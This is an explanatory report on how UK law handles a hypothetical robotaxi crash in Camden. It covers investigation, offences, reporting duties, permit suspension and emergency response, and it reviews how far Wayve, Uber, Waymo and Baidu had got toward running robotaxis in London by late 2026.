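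The police still lead the investigation into a crash. DfT expects them to have all their current powers, including the power to keep the car and other evidence from the scene. They can obtain vehicle data under the same law as for any other car, although a robotaxi will usually have recorded far more, including video of people nearby. A force may ask DfT's agencies for technical help or, if both agree, hand the investigation over to them.

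DfT can run its own investigation at the same time to decide whether the company should keep its approvals. This puts the department in an awkward position, because the investigation might show that its own agencies should not have approved the car.

Part 3 of the 2024 Act should eventually create inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. They will be civil servants whose main purpose is to reduce risk. Part 3 was not in force on 12 June 2026, so crashes during the taxi pilots may not get this kind of investigation.

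### What changes when the Act's own offences begin?

The Act's remaining provisions are due to take effect in the second half of 2027. Even then, the company will not be guilty of a driving offence if its taxi runs a red light. The Act treats running the light as a traffic infraction by the vehicle, for which the Secretary of State can fine the authorised self-driving entity, require it to prevent a repeat, or order it to compensate road users. The Secretary of State cannot take these measures against the entity if the licensed operator's failure was the sole cause of the infraction.

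The new criminal offences mostly concern safety information and unlicensed use.

| Conduct | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Giving officials false safety information, or withholding information they are entitled to | 5 years |
| The same, where the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone | 14 years |
| Using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless it has an authorised self-driving feature engaged and a licensed operator overseeing the journey | 2 years |
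| Causing serious injury through that unlicensed use | 5 years |
| Causing death through that unlicensed use | Life |

Senior managers could also be guilty of the first offence if they consented to it or connived in it. So could the person the company nominated as responsible for the information, unless that person had taken all reasonable precautions.

The 14-year offence would closely fit the crash if the Camden company had hidden test results showing that its cars missed red lights in the rain, but it would not apply if the company had honestly reported everything it knew. Companies therefore have a strong reason to disclose problems, but a cyclist who expects someone to be punished for bad driving may be disappointed.

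None of these offences was in force on 12 June 2026. A company that gives false information during the pilots could still be prosecuted for a general criminal offence, such as fraud. DVSA can also withdraw the company's permit over a materially false statement, even if the company did not know it was false.

### What the company must report, and when

The Department for Transport sets out separate reporting duties for the company under its special order and its permit. The duties under the special order cover the safety and security of the car and the systems that support it, while those under the permit also cover what happens to passengers.

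| Event | Under the vehicle special order | Under the APS permit |
|---|---|---|
| The crash in Camden | First report within 24 hours, fuller report within 30 days | Report as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours |
| Running a red light without hitting anyone | Reportable, with the timing set by the order | Report without unreasonable delay |
| A cyber attack | First report within 72 hours, fuller report within 30 days | No separate deadline |
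| An assault on a passenger | No specific duty | Report within 24 hours |
| Routine performance | Periodic reports, as often as the order requires | Scheduled reports on journeys and failures to complete them |

The deadlines run from when the company learns of the event. If the control room saw the Camden crash at 7.05pm on Monday, both first reports would be due by 7.05pm on Tuesday, and the fuller report under the special order by 7 April.

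Starting with companies' own reports could leave some infractions undiscovered. A collision with a cyclist would be obvious, but a taxi might run a red light at an empty junction without its software detecting the mistake, and the company would then not know to report it. A company with poor monitoring might therefore report fewer infractions than a careful one. Officials should compare the reports with camera records and complaints from the public.

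Under the permit, the company must also report vehicle fires, failures of safety-critical parts, and near misses that could reasonably have caused a crash. The less urgent category includes any incident likely to attract significant bad publicity. The special order requires the company to report suspected and confirmed cyber attacks on both its vehicles and its own organisation. If it cannot yet confirm the details, it must send what it knows and complete the report later.

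Drivers must already report some accidents to the police under section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, and DfT says the company that holds the permit will have to make the equivalent report when there is no safety driver.

### Who can see the information?

Anyone who receives information because of a permit condition commits an offence by passing it on without legal authority. The draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* lists the exceptions. The main ones for the Camden crash are:

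- The police may use the company's accident report as they would use one from a driver, so they can share it with the cyclist.
- The Secretary of State may publish facts about a safety incident if this is in the public interest.
- The Secretary of State may give information to the police, the Health and Safety Executive or another prosecutor investigating a possible crime, and to a court for relevant proceedings.

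The cyclist may also be able to get records directly from the company. DfT expects permit holders to keep records of safety incidents for at least three years and make them available to victims, as far as data protection law allows. These records could matter if the insurer claimed she had ridden in front of the taxi, because the car's cameras would probably have recorded what happened.

Developers and trade bodies wanted the government to protect commercially sensitive data and avoid asking for the same report twice. Road safety groups wanted it to publish safety data routinely. DfT promised to be open about safety, anonymising and combining figures where necessary, and said it would try to avoid duplicate reporting once the full Act is in force. During the pilots, the Camden company still has to report the same crash under both its special order and its permit.

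DfT also plans to ask companies to sign an agreement on sharing non-personal data. It could then pass the data to local authorities, researchers and, where there is public interest, the public. If a company breaks the agreement, DfT may revoke its special order.

### Taking a company's taxis off the road

Regulators can act without a conviction. Under the Permit Regulations, a car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. DVSA can therefore act when a driverless taxi runs a red light, even though there is no driver to prosecute.

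DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit without the company's agreement on several grounds. These include:

- breaking a permit condition or a promise to the Secretary of State
- a serious or repeated traffic infraction by one car, or similar infractions by several
- serious safety concerns about a car, or a car in an unroadworthy condition
- serious or repeated disruption to traffic, or an unacceptable delay to an emergency worker
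- a material change in the circumstances behind the original decision.

If a driverless taxi ran a red light and broke someone's leg, the incident would probably count as serious on its own. Briefly blocking a yellow box would not, but if ten taxis did so at the same junction, DVSA could have grounds to act. A technology trade body feared heavy penalties for small mistakes, so it asked the government to define "repeated". The government kept the draft grounds without adding a definition.

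Ordinarily, DVSA must first tell the company and TfL what it intends to do and why, and give them a deadline for comments. It must consider those comments before it decides, and give reasons if it goes ahead.

In an urgent case, DVSA can suspend the permit immediately and ask for comments afterwards. It must then decide, as soon as reasonably practicable, whether to lift the suspension. It can also make a temporary change, such as banning the cars from one junction, but it cannot use the urgent procedure to withdraw a permit permanently. In the 2025 consultation, 102 of the 125 people who answered supported this procedure. One developer warned that a sudden suspension could threaten a company's survival, and asked for a definition of "urgent", a rapid review and a right to appeal to a court. The regulations include none of these and provide only for an internal review by DVSA.

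If DVSA did not know why the car in the Camden crash had missed the light, it would have good reason to use the urgent procedure, because the other 19 cars would be running the same software. If the company could show within hours that a single damaged camera was the cause, a narrower restriction might be enough.

TfL can comment in both types of case, but it cannot block DVSA's decision or itself suspend the service. If the company agrees to a change, however, DVSA needs TfL's consent, and TfL has six weeks to reply. For example, if the company offered on 10 March to have the junction removed from its permit area, TfL would have until 20 April to answer. DVSA could use its urgent powers to impose the same restriction within a day. The company could also route its cars around the junction without a change to its permit.

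Suspending the permit stops the company from selling driverless rides, but its cars could still drive empty or deliver parcels, because the special order allows them to. If officials thought the software was unsafe, VCA would need to withdraw or restrict the order as well. DfT says the agencies can withdraw an order "if there is due concern", and that a company could lose it by breaking its conditions, including those on reporting. The Permit Regulations give companies a procedure for commenting first, but DfT's pilot guidance does not include one for special orders.

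### What happens when the emergency services arrive?

Crews first have to recognise a driverless taxi, which DfT does not require to carry an external sign or a light showing that the software is engaged. They will usually notice the roof sensors, and DfT recommends that companies give them a list of number plates. Police officers can also check their database to see whether the car is listed as self-driving.

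A police officer can order an ordinary driver to stop under section 163 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, but that power applies to a "person driving". Section 57 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will let officers direct a driverless car itself, using any signal its equipment could reasonably be expected to recognise. The Department for Transport mentioned this power in its April 2026 response to the consultation, but section 57 was not in force on 12 June. For now, the pilot rules require a car to recognise sirens, blue lights and hand signals from people authorised to direct traffic.

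Paramedics kneeling in front of a car that has stopped at a signal need to know that it will not set off again. DfT recommends that each company provide one emergency contact who is available whenever its cars are operating or parked in public. In Camden, the crew could call this contact and ask the control room to immobilise the taxi. The company's incident plan tells crews how to get in and secure the car, and must also explain how to free a trapped passenger and where the electrical systems are.

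A police officer who switches the taxi to manual control and drives it to the kerb is liable for its movements until someone else takes over. Before handing control to another person, the officer should check that they are authorised. Before returning control to the software, the officer has to follow the company's procedure and try to confirm that it has worked. An officer without the right training might reasonably prefer to have the car towed.

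DfT expects companies to offer training to emergency services, which do not have to take part. Firefighters may need it most, since new vehicle designs can change where it is safe to cut into a vehicle. Respondents to the consultation wanted companies to explain how to isolate the electrical system and where to cut, and to supply vehicles for rescue research.

These concerns led to the only change to the draft Permit Regulations, which widened the range of information that responders can receive. If a company gives its cutting guide to the London Fire Brigade, for example, the brigade should be able to pass it to a neighbouring service without committing an offence. The change permits sharing but does not require it. DfT hopes companies will supply the information voluntarily during the pilots, and says it will consider further rules if they do not.

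Good instructions will not help much if the car behaves unpredictably at the scene. The London Assembly Transport Committee has heard about driverless cars hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres. On a narrow street in Camden, a second taxi that stopped unexpectedly behind the first could block an ambulance. DVSA could treat that delay as a separate reason to suspend the permit, even if the second taxi had not touched anyone.

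## How far have Waymo, Wayve and other operators got?

By December 2026, London had one robotaxi service open to paying passengers. Uber and Wayve launched it in September with about a dozen cars, each with a licensed driver at the wheel. Waymo had missed both dates it gave in January and was testing its cars with drivers aboard and no passengers. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had announced plans with Uber and Lyft but had not started a service. No company is publicly known to have an APS permit.

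### Uber and Wayve

Uber and Wayve announced their partnership on 10 June 2025, the day ministers brought the pilots forward to spring 2026. TfL licensed the first Wayve cars as private hire vehicles in August 2026. Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026) reported on 5 August that Uber would offer the first rides "later this summer" to some of the 100,000 people who had signed up.

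Paid rides began on 3 September, in what Wayve (2026) calls the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. Uber owns and operates the cars and Wayve supplies the driving software, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. The Uber app may offer one of the cars to anyone who books an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort. The ride costs no more than usual, and customers can switch to a conventional car before the autonomous one arrives. The cars go anywhere in London except the airports (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

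TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year, and Kersley counted 12 at the launch. The app that offers them has 45,000 other licensed drivers. If each car completed 12 rides a day, the fleet would need almost two years to give everyone on the waiting list one ride.

New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) explains that every private hire vehicle licence lasts a year, so the one-year limit may not be a special restriction. The licences should come up for renewal in August 2027, around the time the rest of the 2024 Act is due to take effect.

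The software does the driving, but a human driver is still in the car, so the companies do not yet save anything on drivers' wages. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene. Apart from that and the sensors, a passenger would see little difference from an ordinary Uber.

### Why they did not need a permit

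Uber and Wayve comply with private hire law, so they do not need the exemption that an APS permit gives.

The companies call the three private hire licences a "triple lock", and the same authority must issue all of them. Uber already had its operator's licence and Wayve's safety drivers had theirs, so until August only the cars still needed licences.

Even if the driver never has to intervene, they must stay in the seat, ready to do so, and they remain legally responsible. They also keep a minicab driver's ordinary duties to disabled passengers.

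TfL licensed the Mustangs as private hire vehicles with a licensed driver in the car, not as automated vehicles, so the licences do not show that TfL thinks the software can drive alone. They also do not contradict Andy Lord's earlier statement that no autonomous vehicle could meet the private hire requirements. TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards* reported that statement in the context of services with no driver.

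TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL* reports that the licences also let the cars operate under the government's code of practice on trials. Connick reminded the Assembly in June that the code does not replace passenger licensing.

There are four lawful ways to run a self-driving car of this kind in London:

| Route | Approvals needed | Who is legally driving |
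|---|---|---|
| Trial without paying passengers | No permit, but the car must be roadworthy and insured, and the company should follow the code of practice | The safety driver |
| Private hire with a driver | TfL licences for the operator, the car and the driver | The private hire driver |
| APS permit with a safety driver | A permit from DVSA, with TfL's consent, and a taxi or private hire licence for the driver | The safety driver |
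| APS permit with no safety driver | A vehicle special order, listing, and a permit from DVSA with TfL's consent | Nobody |

A company that still uses drivers has little reason to choose the third route. It would avoid the operator's and vehicle licences, but DVSA would have to assess the service, TfL would have to consent to it, and the driver would still need the same kind of licence. The main benefit would be practice, because DVSA would already have examined the passenger service by the time the company asked to remove the driver.

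Private hire licensing also gives TfL more continuing control than an APS permit would. TfL licenses each car and driver and can revoke those licences, but it cannot suspend a service that has a permit. Uber and Wayve have started under private hire licensing, so TfL will lose some control over their service if they remove the drivers and move to a permit.

### Waymo's missed dates

Waymo announced in October 2025 that it intended to carry passengers in London during 2026, with a company called Moove running the fleet (Moran, 2025, *Waymo is planning to run autonomous ridehailing in London*). Its cars were on public roads by 9 January 2026, according to Stonham (2026), *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London*.

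*US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London*, a news report reposted by Reportify, gave a target of a fully driverless service by the fourth quarter of 2026. This is more cautious than the September date from Waymo's January event, but the two are compatible if September was the earliest date Waymo thought possible.

| Waymo's target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilot in April 2026 | Tests with a driver at the wheel and no passengers |
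| Public service as early as September 2026 | No passenger service |
| Fully driverless service by the fourth quarter of 2026 | Not launched by early December |

Waymo could not have carried paying passengers without a driver in April, because the permit scheme did not open until 15 May. It could have run a pilot with drivers under private hire law, as Uber and Wayve later did, but it would have needed an operator's licence or a partner that had one.

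September was legally possible but very ambitious. Applications for the pilots opened on 22 May, which left less than 19 weeks until the end of September, and TfL could take six of those weeks to decide on consent. VCA and DVSA would have had about three months to carry out the first assessments of their kind.

The fourth-quarter target now looks out of reach too. If DVSA had asked TfL for consent on 5 December, TfL would have had until 15 January 2027 to answer. TfL could reply sooner, but it has little reason to hurry its first decision.

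It is not clear how many cars Waymo has in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee (2026) put the fleet at 100 in its call for evidence, citing a TechCrunch article of 14 April, but the inquiry's web page, *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026), gives 24. The higher figure may include cars that were in the country but not yet in use. On 19 October, Wolmar gave a rough estimate of "a couple of dozen" self-driving cars on test around London, which is closer to the lower figure.

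At least some of Waymo's cars are left-hand drive. Stonham published a photograph of one, a Jaguar, in the City of London in March. While Waymo is testing, the safety drivers in these cars have to watch London's traffic from the kerb side, though the position of the steering wheel would not matter in a car without a driver.

### Baidu, Lyft and Tesla

On 22 December 2025, the BBC reported that Uber, which is also relying on Wayve, and its American rival Lyft both planned to try Chinese robotaxis in the UK in 2026, using Baidu's technology. In February, Chan listed Baidu among the companies that wanted to join the government's pilots.

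Since then there has been much less news of Baidu than of Wayve or Waymo. In July the London Assembly named Lyft, alongside Uber and Wayve, as a company seeking approval. In August the motoring site Electrifying reported that Baidu and Lyft were working together on tests in London (*Tech firm Wayve has got the first licence from TfL*). Neither partnership is known to have carried a paying passenger in London. When the Assembly called for evidence, the companies had not said how many cars they planned to use.

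Some reports in January said that Tesla was aiming to launch a robotaxi service in London in June 2026. It did not happen.

Paying passengers already ride in cars that use Wayve's software, but Wayve has no driverless service in London. Waymo has run driverless cars in America for years but doesn't yet carry passengers in London. Baidu's London plans depend on ride-hailing partners, one of which already sells rides in Wayve's cars.

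### Has anyone finished "stage one"?

On 4 September, The Next Web reported that no operator had completed "even stage one" of the APS permit process in London. "Stage one" most likely means the first formal stage, in which a company applies and officials check whether its evidence justifies a full assessment. It could also mean the talks that DfT expects before an application.

On the first reading, the statement was still true in mid-October, when Wright reported that none of the three groups planning services had applied to DVSA, because a company cannot pass a preliminary assessment without applying. On the second reading, the statement is harder to check because companies and officials hold these talks in private and nobody announces when they end.

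The statement is less certain as of December. No company is publicly known to have applied since mid-October, but one could have applied without announcing it. EconoTimes reported on 1 November that Uber and Wayve's cars had licensed drivers in them, which rules out a driverless launch by then but not an application.

In July, techUK said "pilot applications" were with TfL. These may have been the applications for private hire licences, which TfL approved a few weeks later.

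### Why has it taken so long?

If nobody had applied by mid-October, DVSA and TfL could not yet have delayed a formal decision, so a good explanation has to show why the companies had not applied. People have offered four explanations, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

**TfL has not published its guidance.** This is the best-documented explanation for the delay. The London Assembly Transport Committee confirmed in October that the guidance was still to come, and techUK had publicly asked TfL and the Mayor to set clear expectations "as early as possible". The Guardian's headline, *London rollout of robotaxis delayed amid lack of guidance*, also linked the delay to the missing guidance. However, the direct claim that TfL caused the delay came from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times. Unnamed TfL sources promised that guidance would follow "shortly"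 in the local news report *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Applying without knowing what TfL wanted would be risky, but companies do not need TfL's agreement to get a special order or have a car listed, and Lord has said that they could deliver shopping or food without its approval. If TfL were the only obstacle, a company could already have been testing or making deliveries with nobody at the wheel, yet the cars Wolmar described in October still had safety drivers. Companies might not think a delivery service worth the trouble, but they would presumably want some driverless miles in London before carrying passengers.

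People in the field disagree about whether the technology is ready. Kaity Fischer, who runs Wayve's robotaxi business, said in June that its technology was "ready to go" (Reeves (2026), in *Self-driving robotaxis to begin carrying passengers on UK roads*). The same month, Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick warned the Assembly that nobody could assume technology tested elsewhere was ready for London. In August he welcomed the supervised rides, mainly for the safety evidence they could produce (University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*).

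Fischer has an obvious interest in the answer. Khastgir's point was that readiness needs proof, not that the cars have failed. The Next Web says the reason for the driver is "legal rather than technical". That is correct about the licence, but it does not show that the cars could manage without a driver.

The companies' passenger safety plans may not be ready either. The committee said it "did not hear convincing proposals" to protect passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion, and it heard of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". DVSA will examine these matters before granting a permit. This explanation has received less attention than TfL's guidance, but it comes from a public body that questioned the operators.

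The evidence that TfL and City Hall are divided comes mainly from Kersley's interviews. He blames infighting at TfL, a Green Party power struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology. His account may well be right, since insiders rarely criticise their employer by name, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

According to the public record, London and the national government disagree over who should control the permits. The Transport Committee can pressure TfL but cannot decide an application, so its opposition to full autonomy for now does not by itself explain why companies have not applied.

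No named source has blamed VCA or DVSA for delaying a particular company, and DVSA could not have been slow to decide on applications it had not received. The national assessment does appear demanding. Burges Salmon calls the vehicle assessment "detailed" and "evidence-driven" and strongly recommends talking to VCA early. Preparing the evidence may take companies many months, which would look like slow progress from outside even if officials responded promptly.

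Part of the delay came from the government, which opened the scheme in late spring, after Waymo's proposed April pilot should have begun. The late opening does not explain why nobody had applied almost five months later. The most likely reasons are that TfL's guidance was missing and that companies still had work to do to prove their cars and services were ready. The public evidence does not show which mattered more, and the answer may differ between Waymo, which already runs driverless taxis in America, and Wayve, whose London service still depends on drivers.
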